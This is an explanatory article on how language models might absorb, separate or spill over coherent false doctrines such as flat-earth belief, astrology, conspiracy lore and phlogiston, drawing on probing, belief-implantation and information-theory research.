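# How language models learn coherent systems of false claims, such as pseudoscience and conspiracy theories

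## What a coherent system of false claims is, and three ways a model could learn it

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. Developers train these models on a huge collection of books, articles, web pages and forum posts, which contains many false claims. Some are isolated errors, but others belong to doctrines such as astrology, conspiracy theories and abandoned scientific theories. Such a doctrine is a *coherent false system*, meaning that its mostly false claims support one another and that a rule can extend them to new cases.

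A model might treat such a doctrine as fact, or it might learn it as something that certain people say. The difference matters to anyone who wants a model to report what is true rather than what is often said. People ask models medical, historical and scientific questions, and for many of those questions the training text contains both the right answer and a confidently stated wrong one.

### Predicting the next word

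Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The persona selection model*, an explainer from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes *pretraining*, the first phase of training, as learning to predict what comes next in a document. The training program feeds in the start of a passage, and the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The program then computes a penalty, the *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90 percent and about 4.6 if it was 1 percent. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, to lower the loss, and the cycle repeats over a vast amount of text.

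This calculation doesn't take into account whether the text is true. If a flat-earther wrote the passage, the model lowers its loss by predicting the flat-earther's next word. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that even a model pretrained on error-free text would generate false statements, especially about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Those mistakes come from gaps in the text, whereas a flat-earth claim is in the text, so a model that reproduces it has predicted well.

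After pretraining comes *fine-tuning*, in which developers continue training the model on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. To make a chatbot, they use dialogues between a user and a helpful assistant. Anthropic describes the resulting assistant as a character that the underlying model simulates. Fine-tuning can also use ordinary documents and the same next-token loss as pretraining, which is how experimenters implant a new claim in a finished model. Evidence from one phase may not apply to the other, because pretraining mixes flat-earth posts with atlases and airline timetables, while fine-tuning on the same posts starts with a model that has already learned geography that contradicts them.

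### Random and systematic error

Suppose a web page dates the first moon landing to July 1996 because someone swapped the last two digits of 1969. This is a *random error*, meaning that a reader could not have predicted it from other false statements in the text and cannot use it to predict errors on other pages.

A horoscope is another kind of mistake, called a *systematic error*. This is a false statement that comes from a rule or theory that also produces many others. In astrology, anyone born in early August is a Leo, and Leos are proud. An astrologer who has never met a woman born on 5 August will therefore write that she is proud, and so will other astrologers. A person or a model that knows these rules could write the horoscope in advance.

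A model has to memorise each mistyped date separately, whereas learning the zodiac rule helps it predict every horoscope in the collection. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this difference by training small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In the other, a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions for each type of problem, and models trained on that version showed no preference for the correct answers.

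### The flat earth and its contact points

Flat-earth writing is a useful example because its claims are specific enough to calculate with. Most versions put the North Pole at the centre of a disc and Antarctica around the rim as a wall of ice. The sun is small and near, and many believers put it about 5,000 km up. Live Science's *How do flat-Earthers explain the equinox?* quotes the Flat Earth Society, an activist group, as saying that the sun circles the North Pole and that "its light acts like a spotlight upon the Earth". The moving spotlight produces day and night, and it also produces the seasons if the circle widens towards December and shrinks towards June.

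A *contact point* is a question that both a coherent false system and well-established knowledge answer, such as what time it is in different places. Do the Math's *A Theory Gone Flat* (2025), a blog post that works through the geometry, notes that flat-earthers seem to accept that noon comes to Los Angeles three hours later than to New York. Their model treats the sun as a spotlight to accommodate this, since a distant sun would light the whole disc at once. But if the sun's height is set to make noon shadows come out right, at about 6,370 km, it never sets. Seen from 35 degrees north at the equinox, the midnight sun would be 22 degrees above the horizon. Lowering it to 50 km would bring it close enough to the horizon for something like a sunset, but it would then pass overhead about 200 times too fast. The disc and the globe therefore agree on clock times but differ on what people see in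 the evening.

Flight times directly contradict the flat-earth map. In *A Novel Estimator of Earth's Curvature (Allowing for Inference as Well)*, Bell, Ledoit and Wolf (2024) measured distances on the map that flat-earthers favour. Santiago in Chile to Auckland in New Zealand is 23,391 km on that map and 9,646 km on the globe. To convert distance into flight time without favouring either one, they used ten roughly north–south routes on which the map and the globe agree, and found that a flight takes 34 minutes plus the time to cover the distance at 905 km/h. By that formula, Santiago to Auckland should take more than 26 hours on a flat earth and about eleven and a quarter on a round one. Real flights averaged 11 hours and 8 minutes across the two directions.

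Flat-earth text can cite real flight timetables as evidence. Science Feedback's *Flight paths are not evidence for a flat Earth* examined a 2025 video whose maker looks for a direct flight from Auckland to Buenos Aires and finds only connections through San Francisco and Houston. He or she then shows that the four cities lie almost in a line on a flat-earth map. The itinerary is real, but the line is an artefact of the map projection, and Air New Zealand flew the route directly before the Covid-19 pandemic. Training text can pair one true observation with two rival explanations, and a model has to predict both.

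### Absorption, separation and spillover

*Absorption* means that the model treats the system's claims as facts, whoever is speaking. A flat-earth answer to a neutral question would reveal it. For example, a child might ask in ordinary words why it gets dark, with no hint of a conspiracy forum, and the model might answer that the sun is a spotlight moving away. One such answer could be an accident of wording, so the test has to be repeated across formats, such as a quiz, an encyclopedia entry, and a piece of navigation code.

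*Separation* means that the model can reproduce the false system but ties it to certain speakers, styles or periods. Such a model writes about the ice wall when given the first lines of a flat-earth forum post, but about the globe when given the first lines of an atlas. A test for separation needs both prompts, because a model that continues the atlas correctly but can't continue the forum post may never have learned the doctrine.

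The training objective gives some reason to expect a model to keep false claims separate from true ones. The same weights have to predict both a flat-earth forum and an atlas, and the loss is lower if the model can identify early which kind of text it is processing. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, develop this argument from the premise that false statements tend to appear together. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the earth is flat. In a set of annotated news articles, they found that pairs of false event mentions appeared together about twice as often as expected by chance. This supports the premise only loosely, because events in news stories are quite different from flat-earth doctrine.

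*Spillover* is a change in the model's answers on matters that the false claims did not state. For example, flat-earth training text might never mention the flight from Santiago to Auckland. If training on that text makes a model put the flight at 26 hours, a time that fits a flat disc, that is spillover. Any model will get some flight times wrong, so detecting spillover requires a comparison with the same model before the flat-earth training, or with an otherwise identical model that never had it. Spillover can also reach beliefs that have nothing to do with the earth's shape. The model might start to doubt the moon landing merely because people who write that the earth is flat often write that the landing was faked.

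These outcomes can occur together. A model might mention the ice wall only when writing forum posts, yet give slightly less accurate flight times than before. Another model might tell everyone that the earth is flat, then plan an eleven-hour flight to Auckland as if the earth were round. Whether the second model has absorbed the flat-earth system depends on what it takes for a model to believe something.

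### What "belief" can mean for a model

Whether a model has learned a false claim could be judged by how it answers direct questions, whether it uses the claim in reasoning, whether it keeps asserting the claim when challenged, and how it represents the claim internally. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured all four after implanting false facts in models, such as the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). They asked about the claim directly and set tasks that depend on the temperature without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They had a second model argue against the claim over four turns, and they also told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. Finally, they compared the model's internal activity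 on the implanted claim with its activity on statements it already treated as true.

A model can satisfy one of the four senses without satisfying the others. One of the models that Slocum and colleagues trained used an inverse cube law of gravity (the real law is an inverse square) to solve physics problems, yet it could identify that law as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a gap between saying a claim and defending it. Its training method made models adopt false facts from the prompt better than prompting alone did, but the models gave up those beliefs when a conversation partner challenged them.

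Some philosophers would not call any of this belief. On a representational view, a believer must have an internal structure that reflects the proposition. On a functional view, it is enough that attributing the belief makes sense of the behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts this more liberal view. It also warns that a model's beliefs shift easily with context, and that a real change of belief is hard to tell from the start of a role-play. For the same reason, it is hard to tell absorption from separation when a model learns from flat-earth text.

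Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a prediction of the functional view. They inferred a single number for degree of belief from a model's outputs and checked whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, it did so well enough that they consider "belief" a useful description. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) summarises a stricter view, held by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, who require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use before attributing a belief and do not accept a single verbal report as enough. The model in the example of the flat earth and the eleven-hour flight would fail the coherence requirement.

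A modest sense of the word "belief" is enough for most experiments. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied models that assert outdated science while playing historical figures. They use "belief" as shorthand for the results of their behavioural tests and internal measurements, and do not claim that a model literally holds beliefs.

### How a truth probe works

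The internal measurement usually comes from a *truth probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. To build a probe, a researcher first collects statements labeled true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" (false). The researcher runs each statement through the model and records the activations at one layer, usually at the end of the statement, so each statement becomes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

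The last step is to fit a linear classifier, which computes

p = σ(θ · x + b)

where x is the list of activations, θ is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the classifier amounts to finding a flat boundary with the true statements on one side and the false ones on the other. The researcher then fixes θ and b and applies the probe to a new statement, for instance that the sun circles above the North Pole. A high score means that the model represents this statement much as it represents truths. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, and for comparisons between models they rescaled the scores so that 0 marks the average false statement and 1 the average true one.

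Critics showed that some early probes failed on statements containing the word "not", which suggested that the probes were detecting something that merely correlates with truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded in *The Geometry of Truth* with sets of simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, together with negated versions and opposites. The negations helped to separate whether a statement was true from how likely its wording was. For example, LLaMA-2-70B rated "France" the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", so the most likely completion made the statement false. In the larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish translations with more than 95 percent accuracy.

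Marks and Tegmark also found that a simple choice of θ works well, namely the average activations of the true statements minus the average activations of the false ones. This direction points from false to true. When they added it to a model's activations on false statements about Spanish words, the model shifted towards labelling them true. In a mid-sized model, with a direction taken from the city statements and their negations, the shift covered 85 percent of the distance between the model's usual verdicts on false and on true statements. The direction therefore plays a part in producing the model's answers, which they could not have concluded from classification accuracy alone.

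Marks and Tegmark could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" because the training statements were all uncontroversial. Ravfogel and colleagues describe what probes find as agreement with the majority of the training data. A probe for truth and a probe for majority agreement would give the same answer about the shape of the earth, since most text describes it as round, but different answers about a myth that most pages repeat.

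## How coherent pseudoscience, conspiracy lore and old science are as text

Flat-earth writing fits the definition of a coherent false system fairly well, since one map produces thousands of wrong distances. Other doctrines may be less coherent. If conspiracy writers disagree about what happened, or astrologers disagree about how to calculate a sign, the training text contains several competing false rules, which may affect a model differently from a single rule.

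### A corpus of conspiracy pages

Much of the evidence on conspiracy writing comes from one collection, the "language of conspiracy" corpus (LOCO). To build it, Miani, Hills and Bangerter (2021) chose 58 websites from those that Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates publishers, scored highest for conspiracy content. For comparison, they chose 92 mainstream websites that came up often in Google searches on the same subjects. In mid-2020 they used Google to search every site for 47 terms, such as "moon landing" and "Princess Diana death", and saved the text of the pages it returned.

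Only 29.6 million of LOCO's 88 million words come from conspiracy sites, and the labels apply to whole websites rather than single pages. When the researchers read 60 pages of each kind without seeing the labels, their judgement matched the label for 85 percent of the conspiracy pages and 92 percent of the mainstream ones. Another weakness, according to *Leave the world(view) behind, but keep the words*, is that some search terms, such as Bigfoot and the supposedly faked death of Elvis Presley, lack the malicious plot that usually defines a conspiracy theory.

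### Shared words and loose paragraphs

In *Interconnectedness and (in)coherence as a signature of conspiracy worldviews*, Miani, Hills and Bangerter (2022) used LOCO to test the psychological idea that conspiracy believers connect unrelated events through one general belief, that the authorities deceive the public. If so, a conspiracy page should move between subjects, yet conspiracy pages on different subjects should resemble one another.

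To measure the links between subjects, they merged synonymous search terms, leaving 39, and drew one network for the conspiracy pages and one for the mainstream pages, joining two terms whenever both had led to the same page. Each term had more links in the conspiracy network, by about one standard deviation. They then repeated the analysis with topics that a statistical method had extracted from the text by grouping words that tend to occur together. The difference was in the same direction but about a third as large.

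They measured cohesion within a page by scoring how closely each paragraph matched the next in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. To check the score, they assembled fake pages from paragraphs of unrelated documents, which averaged 0.36 against 0.48 for real pages. Conspiracy pages were less cohesive than mainstream pages by about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

Finally, they compared the vocabulary of each page with that of the other pages in its group, leaving out pages from the same website or the same search. Conspiracy pages were much more alike than mainstream pages, and this was the strongest result. Page type and length together accounted for 42 percent of the variation in similarity, whereas page type accounted for only 2 to 3 percent of the variation in topic links. Miani and colleagues attribute the similarity to a vocabulary of deception, questioning and negative emotion that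 writers can apply to any event.

None of these scores measures logical consistency. A page on which British intelligence kills Princess Diana and a page on which she is living in hiding would count as similar if both accuse officials of lying. The links in the conspiracy network were also closer to random than those in the mainstream network, which would be surprising if the conspiracy claims followed from a few principles. The study does show that conspiracy pages share a recognisable style, which a model could use to keep their claims separate from others.

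Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring contradiction in *CONSPIRED*. They had two annotators read 59 conspiracy articles, 41 of them from LOCO, and mark passages that showed any of six traits of conspiratorial thinking. Suspicion of official accounts and the assumption of evil motives were the most common traits, while acceptance of contradictory ideas was relatively rare. The annotators looked for traits within each article, so they would not have noticed contradictions between articles.

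There is better evidence that the same people spread several theories. *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (Tschofenig, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7.6 million tweets by 7,416 users from the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Just after users first endorsed one of 15 conspiracy theories, they endorsed another at nearly 20 times the rate for users who had endorsed none. They moved mostly between theories that were close in meaning. All of these users were sampled through hashtags that called the pandemic a hoax, so the figure may not hold for the general public. Still, the tweets are more direct evidence than the news articles that Ravfogel and colleagues used for the premise that false claims appear together.

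### Dead and alive

If the same people spread several theories, they might also accept theories that contradict each other. In *Dead and Alive*, Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012) asked 137 British psychology students to rate conspiracy theories from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three theories gave incompatible accounts of Princess Diana's death: a rogue cell in the secret service killed her, business enemies of her companion's family killed her, or she faked her own death.

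All three correlations were positive. They would have been negative if people who favoured one account tended to reject the others, as one would expect. The correlation was 0.61 between the two murder theories, 0.25 between the faked death and the business enemies, and a statistically insignificant 0.15 between the faked death and the rogue cell. In a second study, with 102 students, those who thought Osama bin Laden was already dead before the American raid in 2011 were somewhat more likely to think he was still alive (a correlation of 0.21).

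Wood and colleagues' explanation was that the theories drew support from a shared belief in a cover-up and not from each other. Students who thought the American government was hiding something about the raid gave both theories higher ratings, and once the analysis accounted for that suspicion, belief in one theory no longer helped to predict belief in the other. Psychologists call a network of beliefs like this a *monological belief system*. The philosopher Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*, criticised both the concept and the study, and noted that two of the three researchers behind the study had since come to see problems with the concept.

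In the first study, the claim that Diana faked her death had an average rating of 1.52 out of 7, so hardly anyone believed it. van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, argued that the positive correlations come mostly from people who believe neither theory. Someone who thinks Diana died in an accident will strongly disagree both that she was murdered and that she faked her death. Enough such people in a sample will produce a positive correlation even if nobody believes both theories.

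To test this, they asked 7,641 people in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States whether they accepted the official account of various events, and had them rate two incompatible conspiracy theories about each. Across all participants, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.40, which replicates the original finding. The correlation was 0.43 among people who accepted the official account but −0.13 among those who rejected it. In the second group, it fell to −0.25 for pairs in which a person is dead according to one theory and alive according to the other. There were exceptions. Among Dutch participants who rejected the official account of climate change, ratings of the claims that the change is natural and that it isn't happening had a correlation of 0.33.

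In the latest reply, *Still very much dead and alive*, Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026) agree that the correlations are uninformative and propose a different test. They count a person as incoherent if the probabilities the person gives to two incompatible theories add up to more than 1. For example, someone who has lost a key can reasonably give a 50 percent chance to the front door and 50 percent to the kitchen, but not 90 percent to each. To apply the test, they converted the ratings from eight earlier studies, with 8,590 participants, into probabilities. Of the people with a strong tendency to believe in conspiracies, 58 percent were incoherent on at least one pair of theories, compared with 11 percent of the rest.

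That standard is rather strict. On the five-point scale used in half the studies, "agree" becomes 0.75 and the midpoint becomes 0.5. A participant who agrees that Diana was murdered and has no opinion on whether she faked her death scores 1.25 and counts as incoherent. Miani and colleagues themselves report that van Prooijen and colleagues found that, on average, fewer than 3 percent of participants endorsed both theories in a pair.

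In a recent experiment, Miani and colleagues gave 469 Americans stories about invented events and asked them directly how probable different explanations were. In one story, an eight-year-old skier disappears for three days. Her father may have hidden her to misuse public funds, or she may have escaped from people who secretly forced her to work. Participants with a stronger conspiracy mentality were more likely to give two such explanations probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent, and their totals exceeded 100 percent by more. Conspiracy mentality made no significant difference when the two explanations were a fall from a cliff and an avalanche.

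These results are reasonably consistent. Few people firmly believe two incompatible theories, but conspiracy believers find several theories too plausible at once, provided that each includes an accusation against somebody. They judge theories by the rule that the official account is false. From this rule, we can predict that a conspiracy writer will reject the official account of the next plane crash, but we can predict little about whom the writer will blame. Conspiracy lore is therefore a weaker example of systematic error than a horoscope, in which the birth date determines the answer.

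### One birthday, two star signs

Horoscopes follow exact rules, but astrologers disagree about which rules to use. Most Western astrologers use the *tropical* zodiac, which starts from the sun's position at the March equinox and divides the sun's yearly path into twelve 30-degree signs. Most Indian astrologers use the *sidereal* zodiac, which also has twelve equal signs but is fixed to the stars. The two zodiacs coincided around the third century. Because the earth's axis slowly wobbles, the equinox point moves against the stars by about one degree every 72 years, and the two zodiacs are now about 24 degrees apart.

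A person born when the sun was in the first 24 degrees of a tropical sign therefore has the preceding sign in the sidereal zodiac. Each sign covers 30 degrees, so this applies to about four people in five, including the woman born on 5 August, whom a Western astrologer would call a proud Leo. The sun was about 13 degrees into tropical Leo on her birthday, which is 11 degrees short of sidereal Leo, so her sidereal sign is Cancer. Astrologers usually describe Cancers as sensitive and attached to home.

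Astrologers also disagree within each tradition. Sidereal astrologers use slightly different starting points among the stars, which can change the sign of someone born near a boundary. Western astrologers have several methods for dividing a birth chart into "houses", each assigned to an area of life such as work or marriage, and the choice of method can move a planet from one house to another.

Each method is internally consistent, and words such as "Vedic" often show which zodiac a page uses. A model could therefore learn both zodiacs without confusion if it also learned when each applies. If a prompt asked only for the sign of someone born on 5 August, the model would have to choose between them, and the tropical answer is far more common in English text.

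### Phlogiston and the weight of tin

Abandoned scientific theories can be more coherent than either astrology or conspiracy lore, because scientists used them to plan experiments. In the early eighteenth century the German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl developed the theory that everything that burns contains a substance called *phlogiston*, which escapes in the fire. Metals contain it too. When a metal is heated in air it turns into a powder, then called a *calx* and now called an oxide, and Stahl explained the change as a loss of phlogiston:

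metal → calx + phlogiston

This equation explained why smelters could recover a metal by heating its calx with charcoal. Charcoal burns almost completely, so the theory held that it was rich in phlogiston, which it could give to the calx. The theory also worked in new cases. In the 1780s the English chemist Joseph Priestley, who thought that the gas now called hydrogen might be phlogiston itself, heated a calx of lead in it. The gas disappeared and metallic lead formed, as the theory implied. The modern explanation is that the hydrogen combined with oxygen from the calx.

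The theory predicted the wrong weights. If tin loses something when it becomes a calx, the calx should weigh less than the tin, but 100 grams of tin produce about 127 grams of calx. Chemists had known since the seventeenth century that some metals gain weight when they become calxes, and by the early 1770s they had confirmed it for many more. In 1774 the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier heated tin in a sealed glass vessel and found that the total weight did not change. When he opened the vessel, air rushed in and the weight rose, because the tin had taken something from the air inside.

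Weight is a contact point in the sense used earlier, since the phlogiston theory predicts a change in weight and a balance can measure it. Some defenders proposed that phlogiston has negative weight, in which case the phlogiston in 100 grams of tin would have to weigh at least −27 grams. But charcoal, supposedly full of phlogiston, leaves only a little ash when it burns, which suggests that phlogiston has positive weight. Others proposed that phlogiston leaves the metal while a heavier part of the air enters it. This version fits the measurements, but only by adding the process that Lavoisier's explanation already required. By the 1780s, chemists who still believed in phlogiston no longer agreed on what it was.

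### Comparing five systems

These examples differ in how many competing versions they have and how many firm facts they contradict, and both differences could affect what a model learns. The table compares five systems on both measures, based on the author's own judgement rather than a count of documents. Two versions are separate if they give different answers to a central question. A fact is firm if people have measured it repeatedly and can check it without accepting either side of the dispute.

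Homeopathy is a medical doctrine from the 1790s. Homeopaths treat an illness with a substance that causes similar symptoms in healthy people, and they believe that repeated dilution and shaking make the remedy stronger. A common strength, 30C, means diluting the substance a hundredfold thirty times, or by a factor of 10⁶⁰. Even starting with 6 × 10²³ molecules of the substance, there would probably be none left after twelve of these steps.

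| System | Competing versions | Firm facts contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Astrology | Several: two main zodiacs, different starting points, different house methods | Few: it uses correct positions for the sun and planets, but its claims about character fail in controlled tests |
| Homeopathy | Few: practitioners share the main rules but disagree about combining remedies | Few but basic: the number of molecules in a dose, the relation between dose and effect, the results of careful trials |
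| Flat earth | Few: mostly one map, with some rivals | Many: flight times, sunsets, lunar eclipses, the stars seen from southern countries |
| Conspiracy theories about Diana's death | Many: different killers and motives, or no death at all | Few: mainly the medical and crash evidence |
| Phlogiston | One main version at first, several by the 1780s | Few: mainly the weight gain of metals and the recovery of mercury from its calx without charcoal |

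Of these, homeopathy and early phlogiston theory seem the easiest for a model to learn as if they were true. Each has a compact set of rules and contradicts few facts outside its subject. Flat-earth belief also has compact rules, but atlases, timetables and astronomy pages constantly contradict them. The Diana theories contradict few facts, partly because a conspiracy argument can consist largely of true statements, but they have no single story for a model to learn. Astrology is in between because its rules are exact but differ between rival systems.

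The number of facts is a crude measure, because some facts appear in far more text than others. The link between dose and effect comes up throughout medical writing, whereas few pages outside the history of chemistry give the weight of tin before and after heating. The number of facts and the number of versions also influence each other, because a false system tends to acquire another version when a fact contradicts it. Chemists invented negative weight after weighing had contradicted their theory, and flat-earthers described the sun as a spotlight to explain time zones.

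## What compression and probability theory predict

A few homeopathic rules can produce thousands of claims, unlike a misprint, which is an isolated error. Information theory measures this difference by how short a text becomes when compressed. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, so the same measure applies to language models.

### The cost of storing an error

If a predictor gives an event probability p, an efficient code can record that event in −log₂ p bits. A word with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. This is the training loss with a different base for the logarithm, so a lower loss means a shorter compressed text. But anyone who wants to decompress the text also needs the model. The *minimum description length* principle, which *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains, therefore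 judges a model by the total

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits that describe the model and L(D | M) is the number that describe the data with the model's help. According to *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026), the first term captures the structure in the data and the second captures what remains random. The rule behind a set of systematic errors belongs in the first term, while each random error adds to the total separately, whether the model memorises it or fails to predict it.

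Suppose that a collection of texts gives wrong distances for 1,000 air routes, each a whole number of kilometres up to 20,000. If the errors are random, each distance takes log₂ 20,000 bits, or about 14.3, and together they take about 14,300. If they come from the flat-earth map, one formula produces them all:

d² = r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂ cos Δλ

Here r₁ and r₂ are the distances of the two cities from the North Pole, and Δλ is their difference in longitude. For Santiago and Auckland the formula gives about 23,400 km, which matches the distance Bell and colleagues measured on the map. The formula might take 500 bits as a line of computer code, and the model needs the cities' coordinates for the true distances anyway. The formula for distances on a globe is about as long. Description length therefore explains why a model would learn the flat-earth map more easily than 1,000 misprints, but for these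 distances it gives the globe no advantage over the map.

Krestnikov applies the same reasoning to the mathematics problems with paired correct and wrong answers. The total is then

L(T₁) + L(T₂) + L(z) + L(answers | T₁, T₂, z)

where T₁ is the correct theory, T₂ is whatever generates the wrong answers, and z records which of the two produced each answer. If the wrong answers are random, T₂ is a list that gets longer with every problem. If they follow a rule about as simple as the correct one, L(T₂) is close to L(T₁), and a learner that minimises the total should give both answers about the same probability.

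This describes an ideal learner. In practice, developers minimise the loss and usually add no explicit penalty for the length of the model. There are still two reasons to expect some preference for short rules. The first comes from *prequential codes*, in which the sender and the receiver train identical models on the text as it arrives and encode each new passage with the model they have so far. The length of the message is the sum of the losses along the way, so it is shorter if the model can learn the rule from few examples. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives a second reason, based on a neural network's weights. It assigns a shorter code to a solution if a larger share of all possible weight settings make nearly the same predictions, and training may be more likely to find a solution that covers a larger share. Neither argument proves that an actual training run favours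 the more compressible theory, and Krestnikov's two attempts to identify compression as the mechanism failed.

### Prediction as a mixture of sources

In a two-part code, as *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes it, the first part tells the receiver which probabilistic source to use, and the second part encodes the sample with that source. Nobody tells a language model the source, so it has to infer it from the text. An ideal predictor would compute

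P(next | text) = Σ P(source | text) × P(next | source)

adding up over all the sources that could have written the text. The first factor is the probability of each source given the words so far, and the second is what that source would write next. If a phrase is 19 times as common in flat-earth writing as in geography books, and the two are equally likely to begin with, one occurrence makes the flat-earth source 95 percent probable.

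Suppose two equally common communities give opposite answers to a yes-or-no contact question. A model that cannot distinguish the communities assigns each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of 1 bit per answer. A model that assigns 95 percent probability to one source, and is right 95 percent of the time, has a loss of 0.07 bits when it is right and 4.3 when it is wrong, or about 0.29 on average. This model has to store the second community's rules and the cues that identify its members. If that takes 10,000 bits, saving 0.71 bits per answer makes up for the extra storage after about 14,000 answers.

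| How sure the model is of the source | Average loss per answer, in bits | Answers needed to repay 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | Never repaid |
| 60% | 0.97 | 344,000 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 53,000 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 14,000 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 10,900 |

Separation therefore depends heavily on how clear the source cues are. The shared vocabulary that Miani and colleagues found on conspiracy pages should make separation worthwhile, but a false claim written in the neutral style of an encyclopedia contains few such cues.

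A community's small size matters less than its share of the answers suggests. If only 1 percent of the answers come from flat-earthers, a model that ignores the source loses an average of 0.08 bits per answer, but about four-fifths of that loss comes from the flat-earth answers, at 6.6 bits each. A model that could identify the source perfectly would save the 10,000 bits after about 1,240 flat-earth answers. If the communities were equally common, it would need 5,000 flat-earth answers.

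Considering only yes-or-no questions also understates the value of the false rules themselves. A flat-earth distance takes about 14 bits to encode if the model does not know the map, so the rules alone save the 10,000 bits needed to describe them after about 700 distances. Recognising the source then saves at most one further bit per answer. A model might therefore learn the flat-earth map well before it learns when to use the map, and at that stage it would sometimes give flat-earth distances in ordinary text. Experimenters would have to test a model repeatedly during training to find out whether this happens.

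Learning to separate sources does not make a model truthful. A child's question about why it gets dark contains no cue about which source will answer, so an ideal predictor relies on how often each source follows such words. This produces the right answer about the shape of the earth, but if 70 percent of the pages that discuss a myth repeat it, the same formula gives the myth a probability of 0.7. Fine-tuning makes the helpful assistant the default speaker, but the formula does not predict which community the assistant's answers will resemble. It also does not predict spillover between sources, because it treats them as separate, while a real network stores them all in the same weights.

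### When agreement is weak evidence

Agreement between sources can be evidence of truth under certain conditions, although the number of pages that repeat a claim is a poor guide. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make the story highly probable, because they would be unlikely to agree if they were lying. According to *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, he also held that coherence cannot raise the probability of truth unless each report has some credibility of its own.

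Whether the reports of a claim are independent matters just as much. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, and each report of it has a *likelihood ratio* of 3, meaning the report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Five independent reports each multiply the odds by 3, for a total factor of 243, which raises the odds to 27 to 1, or a probability of about 96 percent. If all five are copies of one report, they multiply the odds by 3 only once, and the probability is 25 percent.

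Even a small chance of copying can greatly weaken the evidence from several reports that agree. Suppose a report endorses the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, and there is a 10 percent chance that all five reports have one origin. That chance lowers the probability of the claim from 96 percent to about 42 percent. Five independent reports would all endorse a false claim only about once in 3,000 cases, whereas five copies always agree, so unanimous agreement is a sign of copying.

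Coherence among different claims is an even weaker sign of truth than agreement on one claim. Lewis called a set of statements congruent if each becomes more probable when the others are given. Olsson (2007) illustrates how little this requires with a suspect who was at the scene of a crime, owns the right kind of weapon and has paid money into his bank account. Any two of these facts make the third slightly more probable, so the set is congruent. More generally, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), proved that even if witnesses are independent and partly reliable, no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal.

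Flat-earth pages are coherent in Lewis's sense, but thousands of them agree on distances because their authors use the same map. Round-earth pages copy from each other too, but pilots, surveyors and astronomers also made their own measurements.

Next-word prediction does not discount copies of a claim as a rational reader would. If five pages repeat a sentence, a sixth page is more likely to repeat it, so a model lowers its loss by raising the sentence's probability, which is correct for predicting text. Developers usually remove exact duplicates from the training text, but reworded versions of the same claim are harder to find. Only experiments can show whether a trained model discounts these versions as much as a rational reader should under probability theory.

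### Recording who said what

To discount copies, a system would have to distinguish whether somebody made a claim from whether the claim is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called Scientist AI that makes this distinction explicitly. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and several of his co-authors work at LawZero, a research organisation that develops the design. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* illustrates the distinction with the statements "Newton has an apple" and "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666".

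Before training, a program would convert every source into one of two kinds of record. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Nearly everything else becomes a *communication act*, which records that a named source said something at a certain time and place. Bengio and colleagues cite a Flat Earth Society web page, which stated in 2025 that the earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. Flat-earthers use this claim to explain why things fall. The record is true whether or not the earth accelerates, because the page did make the claim.

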